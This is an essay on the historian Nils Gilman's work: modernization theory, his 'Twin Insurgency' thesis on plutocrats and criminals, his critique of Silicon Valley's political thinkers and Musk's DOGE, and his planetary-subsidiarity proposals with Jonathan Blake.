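# Nils Gilman on Silicon Valley ideology, planetary governance and artificial intelligence

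## Gilman's career and the institutions behind the work

Nils Gilman is a historian of ideas who writes about who should hold authority, at what scale, and on the basis of whose expertise. He took his degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, and then worked almost entirely outside academic departments, first in software and consulting, later in university administration and, from 2017, at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. He is now a senior advisor to the institute and deputy editor of its magazine, Noema. Three of his projects have drawn him into arguments about technology and the state. "The Twin Insurgency", a 2014 essay, argues that the very rich weaken governments from above and organized criminals weaken them from below. *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), which he wrote with the political scientist Jonathan Blake, proposes new institutions for problems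 such as climate change and pandemics. Open Insight, which he designed with Ben Cerveny, is a plan for using AI in the democratic life of cities.

Gilman first studied the advice that American professors gave about poor countries during the Cold War. These professors believed they knew where history was going, and they got the chance to act on that belief. Experts of this kind appear again in his later work, sometimes as targets of his criticism and sometimes as allies.

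### Modernization theory and *Mandarins of the Future*

Modernization theory was an American social science theory that flourished in the 1950s and 1960s. Its proponents held that every society moves from "traditional" to "modern" along a single path, that the United States had gone furthest along it, and that experts with money and sound advice could help poorer countries move along it faster. The theory was attractive because colonies were becoming independent, the Soviet Union was offering them its own route to industry, and the US government wanted an alternative to offer them.

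The economist Walt Rostow, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the theory its best-known form in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled "A Non-Communist Manifesto". According to HistoryNet, Rostow had decided at 20 to answer Karl Marx. His answer was that all nations pass through five economic stages: traditional society, the preconditions for growth, "take-off", the drive to maturity, and mass consumption, which looked much like the United States in 1960.

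Gilman finished his doctorate on these thinkers in 2000, and Johns Hopkins University Press published the book, *Mandarins of the Future*, in 2003. It follows the theory through three institutions, which William Quandt's review describes in order. At Harvard's Department of Social Relations, the sociologist Talcott Parsons supplied the abstract vocabulary, including "pattern variables", which are paired opposites such as judging people by achievement or by birth. Gabriel Almond and other political scientists took up the ideas in a committee of the Social Science Research Council. MIT's Center for International Studies, where Rostow worked, carried them into policy.

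Gilman argues that the theory grew out of American worries at least as much as out of anything its proponents had learned about Asia, Africa or Latin America. Americans in the 1950s were confident that their country was a model for the world, but unsure how to define it and anxious about communism. Abroad, "domestically frustrated liberals could act out their social reformist fantasies", a line that Bram De Ridder, a historian at KU Leuven, quotes in a short review of *Mandarins of the Future*. De Ridder also notes an odd disagreement that Gilman found inside American universities. Historians argued that the United States was unique and therefore impossible to copy, but social theorists who read the same histories concluded that everybody should copy it because it was unique.

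The mistake had practical results. A theorist who sorts countries only into "modern" and "traditional" has little reason to study a country's existing institutions, since modernization is supposed to replace them, and also has an excuse for using force. American policymakers came to prefer "developmental dictatorships" to democracies they thought too weak to resist communism.

The theory influenced how the United States fought the Vietnam War. Rostow moved from MIT into government and became President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser. According to *Mandarins, Guns and Money* in The Nation, his plan for the war combined strategic bombing with something like the Marshall Plan, the American program that had helped rebuild Western Europe after 1945. The United States would first destroy the enemy's industry from the air, as it had done to Nazi Germany, and then win over the population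 with development aid. But Vietnam was a largely rural country fighting a guerrilla war, and it had little industry to destroy. The theory held that all nations develop along the same path, which made it easier to overlook how Vietnam differed from Germany.

How much the theory influenced policy is less certain. Joe McCue, reviewing *Mandarins of the Future* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that an academic theory became the dominant security policy of the Johnson administration. McCue, a retired Air Force colonel, recommends the book to officers for that reason. The Nation's account allows a weaker reading, in which Rostow had a plan and needed a theory to go with it. Quandt, who studied at MIT under several of the people Gilman writes about, had reservations but thought that Gilman "mostly gets it right" in portraying them as optimistic liberals with an America-centered view of the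 world, whose self-confidence led them astray, above all in Vietnam.

In *Modernization Theory Never Dies* (2018), Gilman asked why policymakers had not given up modernization theory, which scholars had largely abandoned by the end of the 1970s. His answer was that it is a hopeful story about history that gives policymakers a flattering part.

Gilman has since softened towards his subjects. He told Thomas Roueché, in the interview *Nils Gilman*, that he wrote the book in his early twenties and that it was "pretty acerbic" about the ambitions of mid-century liberals. By the time he finished it, he had read more about the opposition they faced and felt more sympathy for them. He later learned how institutions do and don't change by working inside large organizations for twenty-five years. This background is relevant to his later work, in which he proposes very large plans himself despite having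 written a well-known critique of expert planners.

### Software, scenarios and Berkeley

Gilman has taught occasionally but has never held an academic appointment. He told Roueché that he spent the first six and a half years of his career in technology companies. SOIF's profile of him lists two of them, Salesforce, which sells online customer-management software, and BEA Systems, which made software for connecting a company's programs and databases. He then worked for about seven years as a consultant to what he calls the "three letter agencies" of the American government, in the late years of the War on Terror and the early years of the Obama presidency.

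His biographies from this period list him as research director and scenario planner at Global Business Network and the Monitor Group. Scenario planners write out several different futures for a client and test the client's plans against each. They also look for what they call the "official future", the story about what comes next that people in an organization no longer notice they believe. Gilman was still recommending this habit in Per Capita's podcast *In Conversation with Nils Gilman*, from his time as senior advisor. Scenario planning is nearly the reverse of Rostow's method, which allowed only one future and ranked countries by their distance from it. *Deviant Globalization* (2011), a book on the black-market economy, also dates from Gilman's scenario-planning years.

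From 2014 to 2017 Gilman was associate chancellor at Berkeley and chief of staff to the chancellor. He remembers the job lasting four years, but the Breakthrough Institute's *Nils Gilman* gives three, which fits the dates better. He told Roueché that he was most frustrated by being "constantly held responsible for things over which we had not been given authority". He says the job helped shape his thinking about how to assign decisions to the right level of a hierarchy, the question at the center of *Children of a Modest Star*.

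He joined the Berggruen Institute in the spring of 2017, and his title there has changed often enough to cause confusion:

| Period | Post at the Berggruen Institute |
|---|---|
| From 2017 | Vice president of programs, in charge of research and resident fellowships |
| Around 2023 | Senior vice president for programs |
| By 2024, and still in May 2025 | Chief operating officer and executive vice president |
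| 2026 | Senior advisor |

Gilman's broadest job at the Berggruen Institute was chief operating officer. The institute's older page, *Nils Gilman*, describes him as directing daily operations and the research program, and the Hoover Institution's *Oral history interview with Nils Gilman* (2025) adds the role of executive editor of Berggruen Press, the institute's book imprint. Biographies that call him senior advisor no longer mention operations or the research program, so it would be wrong to describe him as the institute's current head of research.

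The World Health Summit's 2026 speaker biography, *Nils Gilman*, does list him as research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel. It also describes a project with Georg Seifert of the Charité hospital in Berlin on "planetary salutogenesis", the study of how governments might promote the conditions that keep people and ecosystems healthy instead of treating disease afterwards. The biography announces a book, *Three Visions, One Planet*, as forthcoming from Tre Oci Press, but there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had come out.

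### The Berggruen Institute and its programs

Nicolas Berggruen, a billionaire investor who runs the private investment company Berggruen Holdings, funds and chairs the institute. He founded it in 2010 with the journalist Nathan Gardels. In 2022 it had 30 staff and spent just under $19 million, and in 2024 it had an endowment of $1 billion. It has centers in Beijing and Venice, pays for a research center at Peking University and awards an annual $1 million prize for philosophy and culture.

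In its early years the institute mainly convened people. Gilman told Roueché that it assumed there were already people with good ideas about the world's hard governance problems, and that someone needed to bring them together. The Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016 persuaded the institute that government institutions were in much worse condition than it had thought. It decided to develop its own ideas and hired Gilman to build a research program for that purpose.

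Gilman is most identified with a program on the Planetary, his and Blake's word for processes that cross borders whatever states do, such as the spread of a virus or the build-up of carbon in the air. They reserve "global" for things people move on purpose, such as goods and money. The Berggruen Institute's *The Planetary* lists the program's results, including a 2024 summit in Venice, workshops on a "multispecies constitution" and a study of the politics of translating whale communication. Gilman gave an opening address at the summit and edited a Berggruen Press volume called *The Planetary*. Blake led the research day to day, according to a joint interview the two gave the Rockefeller Foundation before their book appeared; Gilman oversaw research and fellowships across the institute.

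Much of the Berggruen Institute's philosophical work on AI concerns what intelligence is. In a book the institute features, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas treats life and intelligence as closely related forms of computation, which grow more capable as simple parts cooperate. In economics, the institute promotes "universal basic capital", on the premise that AI is separating the growth of wealth from jobs and wages, so that the gains go to whoever owns the machines. It points out that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of equities. The policy would give everyone an ownership share through savings and investment accounts, so that governments do not rely only on redistributing income afterwards. The institute also presents Engaged California, in which the state government uses digital tools to bring residents into policy discussions.

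Gilman seems to have had a research head's general role in these AI projects. In its descriptions, the institute credits Agüera y Arcas with the work on intelligence and does not name Gilman in connection with universal basic capital or Engaged California. Neither should be taken as his position without a statement from him.

The same caution applies to Noema, which the institute publishes online and in print. It grew out of The WorldPost, which the institute started in 2014 with HuffPost and later ran with The Washington Post. Noema describes itself as promoting no "particular set of national, economic or partisan interests". It prints long essays by many outside writers on AI and other subjects, and some of these essays have won journalism prizes. Gilman need not agree with every essay he helped to publish as an editor. But he and Blake first set out parts of their planetary argument in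 Noema while both were on its editorial staff, so its publication there does not show that independent editors found it convincing.

### Gilman on think tanks and donors

Gilman has spoken with some warmth about his funder, Berggruen. He told Roueché that before taking the job he asked Berggruen how the institute should be remembered in 50 years, and Berggruen replied that it should be remembered as the place where the most interesting people ask the most interesting questions. Gilman found this remarkable because founders usually want to promote something specific, "like tax cuts for the rich", or a favorite method.

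Gilman is describing his employer here, and his account fits the institute only in part. The institute runs colloquia on planetary metaphysics, and these are plainly not lobbying for lower taxes. But universal basic capital is a definite proposal that an investor can accept fairly easily, since it spreads the ownership of capital more widely and depends on capital continuing to earn returns. This does not show that Berggruen has steered Gilman's conclusions, but it suggests that Gilman is too generous when he calls the founder's aim "completely open-ended".

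In *The Quiet Power Behind Policy* (2025), Gilman argues that think tanks matter because they change which problems people think worth solving and which solutions sound respectable. He grants that many politicians look to policy intellectuals for reasons to do what they have already decided, but he rejects the idea that supplying those reasons is all policy intellectuals do. His examples are the Center for American Progress under Joe Biden and the Heritage Foundation, with its Project 2025, under Trump. He argues that a think tank's influence ultimately depends less on the quality of its ideas than on "the proximity of its allies to actual power".

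The essay does not mention donors. This is a serious gap, since money helps determine which ideas an institution supports long enough for them to reach a politician who wants them. The omission is also surprising because Gilman's "The Twin Insurgency" is about what the very rich do to public institutions.

He is more direct about the institute's distance from ordinary voters. At the Venice summit, the researcher Holly Jean Buck remarked that the event was just what the conservative rural communities she studies fear, a room of technocrats making decisions for them. When Roueché put this to him, Gilman agreed that the institute has "an unquestionably elite theory of change". He added that deep change usually also needs pressure from below, and cited the American civil rights movement, in which Thurgood Marshall fought through the courts while Martin Luther King led marches. The example is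 a good one, but it also shows the institute's difficulty, because Marshall had a mass movement alongside him and Gilman did not name one that is asking for planetary institutions.

Gilman's defense is that a think tank can wait. He borrows this argument from the free-market economist Milton Friedman, with whom he disagrees about almost everything else. Friedman thought policy intellectuals should keep an idea alive until events turn it from impossible to inevitable. Friedman went from the margins to a Nobel Prize this way, but many other unfashionable ideas never gained acceptance, and Gilman concedes that his own may end up in "the dustbin of history".

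## The Twin Insurgency and the critique of Silicon Valley's political thinkers

In June 2014 Gilman published "The Twin Insurgency", an essay on how the very rich and organized criminals weaken the state, in the politics and foreign policy magazine The American Interest. He returned to the subject of the rich in 2025, when Elon Musk was running a cost-cutting office inside the US government and other technology investors were advising the president. Gilman thought events had largely proved him right. But in 2014 he had described people who wanted to escape the state, and by 2025 many of them were working for it or selling to it.

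### The argument of 2014

Gilman begins with the years from 1945 to 1971, when almost every government, capitalist or communist, justified itself by promising to enlarge the middle class and shield it from misfortune. He calls this kind of government the "social modernist" state. The modernization theorists he wrote about in his first book had wanted to export the American version. Western governments taxed the wealthy to pay for health care, pensions and schools that everyone used. Gilman thinks the wealthy mostly tolerated this, partly because the Cold War had made alternatives to capitalism easy to imagine.

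In the 1970s these states began to fall short of their aims. Inflation and stagnation in the West broke the agreement that workers and owners would share the gains from rising productivity. Central planning in the East proved inefficient as well as repressive. The debt crisis of the early 1980s ended the hopes of many countries in the global South that had tried to industrialize by replacing imports with local goods. Governments responded by lowering their ambitions. They privatized and deregulated, and after 1989 many no longer claimed to be making society more equal, only to be giving individuals a chance.

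Gilman argues that this retreat made room for the plutocrats. Many older fortunes came from factories whose workers were also customers, so owners had some stake in local wages. The typical new fortunes came from finance and high technology, which employ few people and sell worldwide. Their owners could live in gated communities, fly privately and send their children to exclusive schools, and they began to resent paying for public services they never planned to use. As they withdrew their money and interest, the services got worse, which gave them, and then the upper middle class, more reason to withdraw.

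Criminals profited from the same retreat. In Latin America, Africa and the former Eastern bloc, the economic reform programs of the 1980s and 1990s cut subsidies, pensions and state jobs while opening borders to trade. Many people had to find new ways to make a living, and smugglers could profit from the differences between countries' laws. Groups such as the First Command of the Capital in Brazil and the Zetas in Mexico grew large enough to matter politically. They used violence on a scale that challenged the state's monopoly on force, and some criminal groups provided justice and health care where the government had stopped doing so.

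Gilman pairs the two groups because a cartel boss and a billionaire with an offshore account both want the state to keep providing roads and hospitals but to be too weak to interfere with them. Classic revolutionaries, by contrast, meant to capture the state and use it. The result, in his view, is a patchwork of "microsovereignties" in which a person's rights depend more on location and money than on citizenship. These include gated communities, tax havens and special economic zones for the rich, as well as districts where gangs hold the real power.

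He doubted that such a patchwork could last. Anyone crossing it would have to keep working out whose rules applied, and would pay lawyers in the rich zones and gangsters in the others. Customers and foot soldiers could also defect to another zone. The middle classes had the most to lose, since they lacked the money to join the insurgency of the rich and the ruthlessness to join the criminal one.

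Gilman separates plutocratic insurgency from kleptocracy. Kleptocrats hold office and use state institutions to rob the population. Plutocratic insurgents want to "neutralize those institutions in order to facilitate private-sector looting", so they work for lower taxes, lighter regulation and smaller budgets for public goods. He adds that the two may overlap in practice. The distinction helps identify which cases support his thesis. An investor who lobbies to shrink the tax office seems to fit it, but a minister who steers contracts to his own company looks like a kleptocrat.

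Robert Bunker, a security scholar who wrote for the US Army War College, had been developing the idea of plutocratic insurgency since 2011, and Gilman's *Plutocratic Insurgency* (2012), notes on an exchange between the two men, credits him with the phrase. Four months before "The Twin Insurgency" appeared, Bunker (2014), in *Not Your Grandfather's Insurgency*, described multinational companies and global elites trying to escape the taxes, regulations and ultimately the political authority of states. He credited the companion idea of criminal insurgency to John Sullivan, who had applied it to Mexico's drug conflict in 2008. Safranski, in *New Book from SWJ! The Plutocratic Insurgency Reader*, quotes Bunker's recollection that Gilman's essay began as the foreword to a book from this research and became "by far the best known" of these writings. Gilman mainly contributed the history and the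 pairing of the two insurgencies.

Branko Milanovic, an economist known for his work on inequality, took a similar view. In *The two insurgencies* (2016), he found no single part of Gilman's argument new but praised him for fitting the parts together. He wrote that a man who flies by private jet and hides money in the Bahamas is, like a people-smuggler in Mali, reacting to the state's withdrawal and helping to prolong it. He wanted to add an ideology to the explanation, the belief that getting rich is admirable however one does it.

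Milanovic also objected that Gilman applied the word "criminal" only to the insurgency at the bottom. He thought that business, crime and politics were merging at the top as well. In Russia and Ukraine, men close to the government had become billionaires by stealing state property. In richer countries, politicians used past or future office to obtain speaking fees and donations. The disagreement is bigger than Milanovic suggested, because the plutocrats he described are already inside the state, whereas Gilman's want distance from it.

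### Silicon Valley's organic intellectuals

In *Silicon Valley's Organic Intellectuals*, a Substack essay from around the middle of 2025, Gilman turned from what the technology elite does to what it believes. The title borrows a term from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who wrote in a fascist prison in the 1920s and 1930s. Gramsci thought that traditional intellectuals, such as philosophers and artists, believe they stand above social classes but usually serve the dominant one. Organic intellectuals come out of a rising class, take part in its work, and explain to its members and everyone else why it deserves to lead. Gramsci had the working class in mind, but Gilman finds organic intellectuals among founders and investors, whose essays and podcasts defend the kind of society their companies are trying to build.

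Gilman describes what these men oppose by drawing on James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of why ambitious state plans fail. Scott used "high modernism" for the belief that experts can redesign a whole society on scientific lines. A government with this belief must first make society "legible", or simple enough for officials to count and manage. It standardizes surnames and property rights, plans whole cities such as Brasília, and merges farms into collectives. Such plans leave out the practical knowledge of the people who live there, which Scott called *metis*. When an authoritarian state imposes them on people who cannot resist, the result can be a disaster.

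Gilman profiles seven men, including the investor Peter Thiel and Stewart Brand, the creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*. He argues that all seven distrust the high modernist state, though they disagree sharply about what should replace it.

Curtis Yarvin, who used to blog as Mencius Moldbug, thinks that democracies cannot make clear decisions and that universities and the press, which he calls the "Cathedral", already govern America without answering to anyone. As an alternative, he proposes "neocameralism", in which a chief executive with absolute authority would run the state like a company.

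Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who was briefly a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants many small states that people choose for themselves. In his "network state", people who share a moral commitment meet online, build trust and a cryptocurrency economy, and together buy pieces of land around the world. Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter explain in *We need network societies, not network states* that the last step is diplomatic recognition from existing governments.

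Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the same firm, thinks entrepreneurs and markets solve problems better than officials do. He expects government to matter less as technology advances, but he has no design for a new state. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, worries that one company or government will monopolize AI. He founded SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. He hopes that many such AI agents, working together, will grow into a planetary-scale intelligence.

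Gilman treats the whole group as decentralizers, which fits Srinivasan and Goertzel much better than Yarvin. Yarvin's sovereign is about as centralized as a government can get, so Gilman has to argue that Yarvin belongs because he would get rid of the bureaucracy. In the comments, one reader told Gilman that Brand and Yarvin had little in common, and another argued that today's "tech right" had deliberately rejected the California optimists of the 1990s. Gilman replied that grouping them brought out a shared "hostility to the high modernist state".

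The break with the 1990s is less complete than that reader thought. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, quotes Andreessen telling The New York Times that the "Californian ideology", the decade's mix of counterculture and faith in markets, was "real and correct". Still, a shared dislike of one kind of state is a weak reason to treat seven people as one school.

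Gilman's main criticism is that most of these writers avoid the subject of power. They describe networks and voluntary communities but rarely explain how members would settle a conflict, who would protect a minority, or who would answer for a failure. He suspects them of assuming that good enough software will make these questions go away, and he recalls that several of them got annoyed when someone raised them. He exempts Yarvin, who at least states plainly that one person should decide.

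The charge fits Goertzel and Andreessen, at least as Gilman describes them. Someone still has to decide what people may sell in a decentralized AI market and who pays when AI does harm. The charge is less fair to Srinivasan, whose answer is that people decide by leaving.

### The case for exit

The answer draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished two responses to an institution that is getting worse. Members can stay and complain, which he called "voice", or leave, which he called "exit". Srinivasan relies on exit. If a community can keep its members only by treating them well, even a founder with a great deal of power has to use it carefully. Members can also escape a bad rule without winning an election, which helps most those who would lose every vote.

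Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reads Srinivasan sympathetically in *What do I think about network states?* (2022). Buterin says Srinivasan accepts that people need political communities with some moral force, and denies only that they must stick with the present ones, which represent their values less and less. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz and Balaji Srinivasan on Netscape and Network States*, the two investors compare these projects to Shenzhen, one of the special economic zones where China tried out new rules before changing the whole system. The comparison is a serious reply to anyone who has read Scott. High modernist plans did so much damage partly because planners imposed one design on everybody, and a small experiment that people can leave does less harm when it fails. Goertzel's worry about monopoly is also reasonable, since everyone else would depend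 on the good conduct of whoever controlled the most capable AI.

But leaving costs money. Gilman remarks that these systems are opt-in "assuming one can pay", and a person with elderly parents or the wrong passport may not be able to move. Even a friendly review, Econlib's *Balaji-land*, points out that members of a network state would still live somewhere and have obligations there. Unless that changes, they would belong to something like an international club. Shenzhen does not solve this problem, because the Chinese government created the zone and set its limits. A network state would likewise need permission from someone who already controls territory, which again raises Gilman's question of who decides.

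### Twitter and DOGE as evidence

Gilman cites Musk, who is not one of the seven, as evidence of how these ideas work in practice. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created to cut costs and reorganize federal agencies. Gilman describes the same "chainsaw approach" in both places. Musk dismantled Twitter's content moderation teams, abruptly revoked its policies and showed contempt for regulators. Gilman infers that this approach rests on a theory that AI software from people like Musk will fill the gap once the old institution is gone. Gilman writes that the result at X was more misinformation and harassment and a loss of civic trust.

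This is weaker evidence than Gilman suggests. Musk controlled Twitter as its owner, and DOGE took its authority from a president. Neither was decentralized, and no citizen opted in to DOGE. Musk's conduct therefore offers very little evidence of how a network state or a decentralized market in AI would turn out. If it tests any of these theories, it tests Yarvin's, and Yarvin is the one writer Gilman did not accuse of being vague about power.

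Once Musk had some control of the government through DOGE, he cut its services, but he also made it better at keeping track of people, which does not fit Gilman's account of what these men oppose. In *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), Quinn Slobodian, a historian of capitalism, describes Musk's staff connecting databases that agencies had kept apart and turning paper records into searchable files, partly to identify immigrants for detention and expulsion. He calls this making parts of the government "legible to each other". Legibility is Scott's term for what high modernist states wanted.

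### Secession or government contracts

In a post from early 2025, "Revisiting the Plutocratic Insurgency", Gilman granted that parts of his 2014 essay had dated but thought he had got the technology rich "about right". With DOGE, he wrote, "the mask is off", and the technology rich meant to destroy any institution of social care that might touch their money or privileges. He also found support in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), by his friend Slobodian. The book follows libertarians who wanted to break up nations into zones with their own laws, such as free ports and tax havens, where voters could not restrain capital. One was Thiel, who called for "an escape from politics in all its forms" and, as Crooked Timber's *In the Zone* (2023) recounts, proposed to achieve this by increasing the number of countries.

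Slobodian's book supports Gilman's account of what these people wanted. It gives less support to the idea that they were escaping the state, because governments usually set up the zones and can take them back, as Beijing has shown in Hong Kong.

Slobodian has since moved away from the language of secession. In the Taipei Times (2024), he called talk of exit "free-riding by another name" and suggested "techno-contractors" as a better label for the people who promote it. Srinivasan spent years attacking the federal government, then deleted his Twitter history in early 2017 when he was being considered to lead the Food and Drug Administration. Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded, was getting nearly half its revenue from public money. The word "government" does not appear in Andreessen's 5,000-word manifesto of 2023, although his firm spent far more on lobbying than other venture funds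 and backed companies that wanted defense contracts.

Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff have built a theory, which they call Muskism, on such cases. In an interview with Public Seminar (2026), Tarnoff argues that the state is gaining capacity, but through private companies on which it then depends. In his account, secession sounded plausible while technology fortunes came from advertising and consumer software, but AI needs so much capital and energy that its owners want the government as a partner. Thiel no longer talks about secession as he did in the 2000s. Gilman ought to find this explanation persuasive, because in 2014 he too explained the beliefs of the rich partly by how they made their money.

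*Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, 2025), whose author identifies with the industry, gives the sympathetic version of this story. It argues that people in tech want a capable government, and that they now resemble Alexander Hamilton, who built up national power, more than Thomas Jefferson, who distrusted it. The best evidence is a 2017 study by David Broockman and two colleagues. Only 24% of the technology elites they surveyed wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The founders and leaders surveyed also favored higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, though 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers.

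These figures are evidence against Gilman's picture of a class in revolt against taxes. But they reflect what founders in general told researchers in 2017, and may be a poor guide to the few billionaires Gilman has in mind or to what anyone did in 2025. The American Affairs writer also concedes that the technology people around Trump were only one faction.

Evgeny Morozov, a longtime critic of the industry, also sees its leaders moving into government, but is much more critical of the change. In *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, published in The Ideas Letter, he describes "oligarch-intellectuals" who began by prophesying the future and now shape the policies that would make their prophecies come true. For example, an investor who has bet that cryptocurrency will replace banks can push for rules that make this more likely. Morozov expects this to end badly, and compares Musk's circle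 to Soviet officials who drove out critics and so lost sight of what was going wrong.

Morozov also uses Gramsci, but he thinks these men speak for capital, whereas Gilman describes a class whose members share a technical outlook. Morozov is more convincing. He cites a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries, in which tech workers were more liberal than almost anyone outside arts and entertainment. Only two other industries had a wider political gap between workers and their bosses. Workers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon had also rebelled over issues including military and immigration contracts. If Thiel and Yarvin are the organic intellectuals of a class, many tech workers do not seem to belong to it.

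By Gilman's own definitions, a technology elite that takes government posts and contracts is mostly not seceding from the state. He wrote in 2014 that plutocratic insurgents "do not seek to take over the state". In a note to the same essay, he set China apart because its super-rich depended on the state and the Communist Party, and he described the East Asian norm as "rent-seeking rather than insurgency". A company that lives on defense contracts and lobbies for more looks much like a rent-seeker. Gilman can reply that the goal matters more than the method, and DOGE did cut public programs. He also allowed in 2014 that the rich might manipulate tax and regulatory agencies against their competitors. But if both fleeing the state and running it confirm the thesis, it is hard to say what would count against it.

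Gilman's thesis holds up better without the idea of exit. His plutocrats wanted freedom from control, and a supplier that the government cannot replace has a good deal of it. SpaceX provides almost all of the US government's launch capacity, and Slobodian illustrates the danger with Musk's decision in late 2022 to turn off the company's Starlink internet service for Ukrainian forces in the field. A company gains this kind of autonomy when the state depends on it, and a dependent state need not be poor. This autonomy would be compatible with cuts to social programs alongside generous spending on defense, border control and data systems, while a general tax revolt should reduce spending on all of them.

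The remedy would also be different, because higher taxes on the rich might pay for better public services but would not by themselves free a government from its suppliers. Tarnoff's example is New York City, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani has moved to cancel consulting contracts and have city staff do the computer work.

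## Planetary subsidiarity and whether it fits AI

Gilman also wants national states to give up some of their power, but to other public institutions instead of to founders and investors. In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), he and Jonathan Blake propose moving a few decisions up to new bodies with authority over the whole planet, and many more down to cities and regions. They developed the plan mainly for climate change and pandemics. They mention AI only briefly in the essays and interviews where they present the plan, so most of the case for applying it to AI is inference.

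### How the national state came to dominate

Blake and Gilman begin with history because people tend to assume that the national state has always existed. In *Governing In The Planetary Age*, a Noema essay from early 2021, they point out that in the 1940s as much as half of the world's population still lived in colonies, protectorates, mandates and similar arrangements. The architects who designed the United Nations building in New York in 1947 provided seats for 70 member states. The organization had 57 members then and has 193 now.

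Many colonial leaders, especially in Africa and the Caribbean, at first wanted a place in the welfare states their rulers were building in Europe. They turned to independence when the Europeans refused. Blake told Long Now (2024), a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, that even Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Jawaharlal Nehru of India had preferred other arrangements. World government also had considerable support. In a 1946 Gallup poll that the book cites, 54% of Americans wanted to turn the UN into a world government with its own military.

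The Cold War ended most of these hopes, and rich countries feared that a world federation would redistribute their wealth. Governments everywhere also made economic development their main goal, and the national state looked like the best way to achieve it. The modernization theorists Gilman studied in his first book had helped to set that goal.

This history shows that things could have gone differently. It is weaker evidence that people could live well without sovereign states, because most people without one in 1945 lived under an empire and had good reasons to want to leave it.

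### Why it is the wrong size

The difference between global things, which people move on purpose, and planetary things, which cross borders regardless, matters for institutions. A trade body can reasonably answer to governments, because governments can change how their countries trade, but a virus spreads whether or not governments agree to it.

In practice the two overlap. Blake and Gilman note in *Children of a Modest Star* that the Black Death took eight years to get from Kyrgyzstan to Crimea, while globalization allowed the COVID-19 virus to reach Europe and North America from Wuhan within three weeks.

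Nation states are too small to manage planetary problems and often too big to deal with their local effects. Carbon from any tailpipe warms the whole planet, but the effects differ by place. Los Angeles has to deal with fire and drought, and Miami with hurricanes and rising seas. Gilman thinks Los Angeles could learn more about handling fire and drought from Perth or Cape Town than from Miami.

Blake and Gilman blame the failures of international bodies on the fact that these bodies answer to their member states. Their Aeon essay, *Governing for the planet*, quotes the 1992 UN climate convention, which committed its signatories to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but also reaffirmed their "sovereign right to exploit their own resources". The essay opens with the World Health Organization (WHO), whose members missed their May 2024 deadline for a pandemic treaty. Poorer countries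 did not want to share samples of new pathogens without a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines, and politicians in the United States and Britain objected to any loss of sovereignty. WHO members adopted an agreement a year later but left the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines to a separate annex.

The climate agreements show the same difficulty. The Kyoto Protocol had stronger binding rules but lacked major emitters, while the Paris Agreement won wide participation by letting countries set their own commitments. One Earth's *Children of a Modest Star* quotes the book's statement that "while operational responsibilities have migrated, sovereignty has not."

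Still, sovereign states have sometimes managed a planetary problem. *H-Diplo Roundtable XXVI-24* (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025) contains three reviews of the book and a reply from Blake and Gilman. One reviewer, Simon Dalby, who studies climate and geopolitics, thinks the agreements that protect the ozone layer worked because they were flexible and encouraged research. He takes this as support for Blake and Gilman's interest in practices over territory. But Blake and Gilman themselves list ozone depletion as a planetary problem, and ordinary treaties between states dealt with it. Sovereignty seems to be a more serious obstacle when cooperation demands more of states.

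### Carbon emissions at three levels

Subsidiarity is a principle, first Calvinist and later Catholic, for dividing authority between large and small institutions. A larger institution should take over a task only when a smaller one cannot manage it. Blake and Gilman add the purpose of keeping the planet habitable and letting humans and other species flourish. Their planetary subsidiarity gives authority over an issue to the smallest institution that can govern it effectively for that purpose. For some issues, that institution has to cover the whole planet.

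For carbon emissions, they propose a Planetary Atmospheric Steward. It would collect knowledge about the climate, as the UN's scientific panel does now, but also have the power to act on it. The steward would set limits on net greenhouse gas emissions, such as an annual maximum for the whole planet. They call these limits "not suggestions or aspirations, but enforceable rules" in a passage of the book that Gardels quotes in a review for Noema.

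National states would then decide who bears the cost. A government might compensate a coal region, for example, or ask some industries to cut more than others. Blake and Gilman leave this to national states because no other institution has redistributed wealth on a large scale. Cities, provinces and villages would work out how to make the cuts under local conditions, preferably in networks with similar places. They could exceed the required cuts but not refuse them.

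A second body, the Planetary Pandemic Agency, would watch for new diseases where people come into contact with wildlife and livestock. It could declare an emergency, tell national and local governments when to activate their pandemic plans, and lead the production and distribution of vaccines.

Blake and Gilman deny that this amounts to world government. Each planetary body would deal with one problem and have no general powers, and national states would keep their armies and most economic policy. Unlike UN agencies, the new bodies would put experts in charge and answer to what Blake and Gilman call "new forms of democratic publics".

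The carbon example leaves out a step. Before a national government can share out its cuts, someone has to divide the planet's limit among countries. India and the United States would disagree about the division, and no national government can settle it for both. The steward would therefore decide which countries may grow richer by burning fuel, although Blake and Gilman want to leave redistribution to national states. By their own account, fear of redistribution helped to defeat world federalism in the 1940s.

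### Enforcement, accountability and the choice of level

Sabine Selchow, another H-Diplo reviewer, thought that the open questions outweighed the solution. Blake and Gilman list many of these questions in their own conclusion. They ask how planetary institutions would enforce their decisions, a problem one friend kept raising by asking them, "Where are the guns?" They also ask how the institutions would be funded and who would appoint their staff.

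In their reply to the roundtable, they don't say how to deal with a government that ignores its carbon limit. They mostly defend proposing institutions at all, against scholars who prefer to question the concepts, and complain that critique "has not moved the needle" on emissions or extinctions. That is a fair answer to Selchow, who wants a new language before any new institutions.

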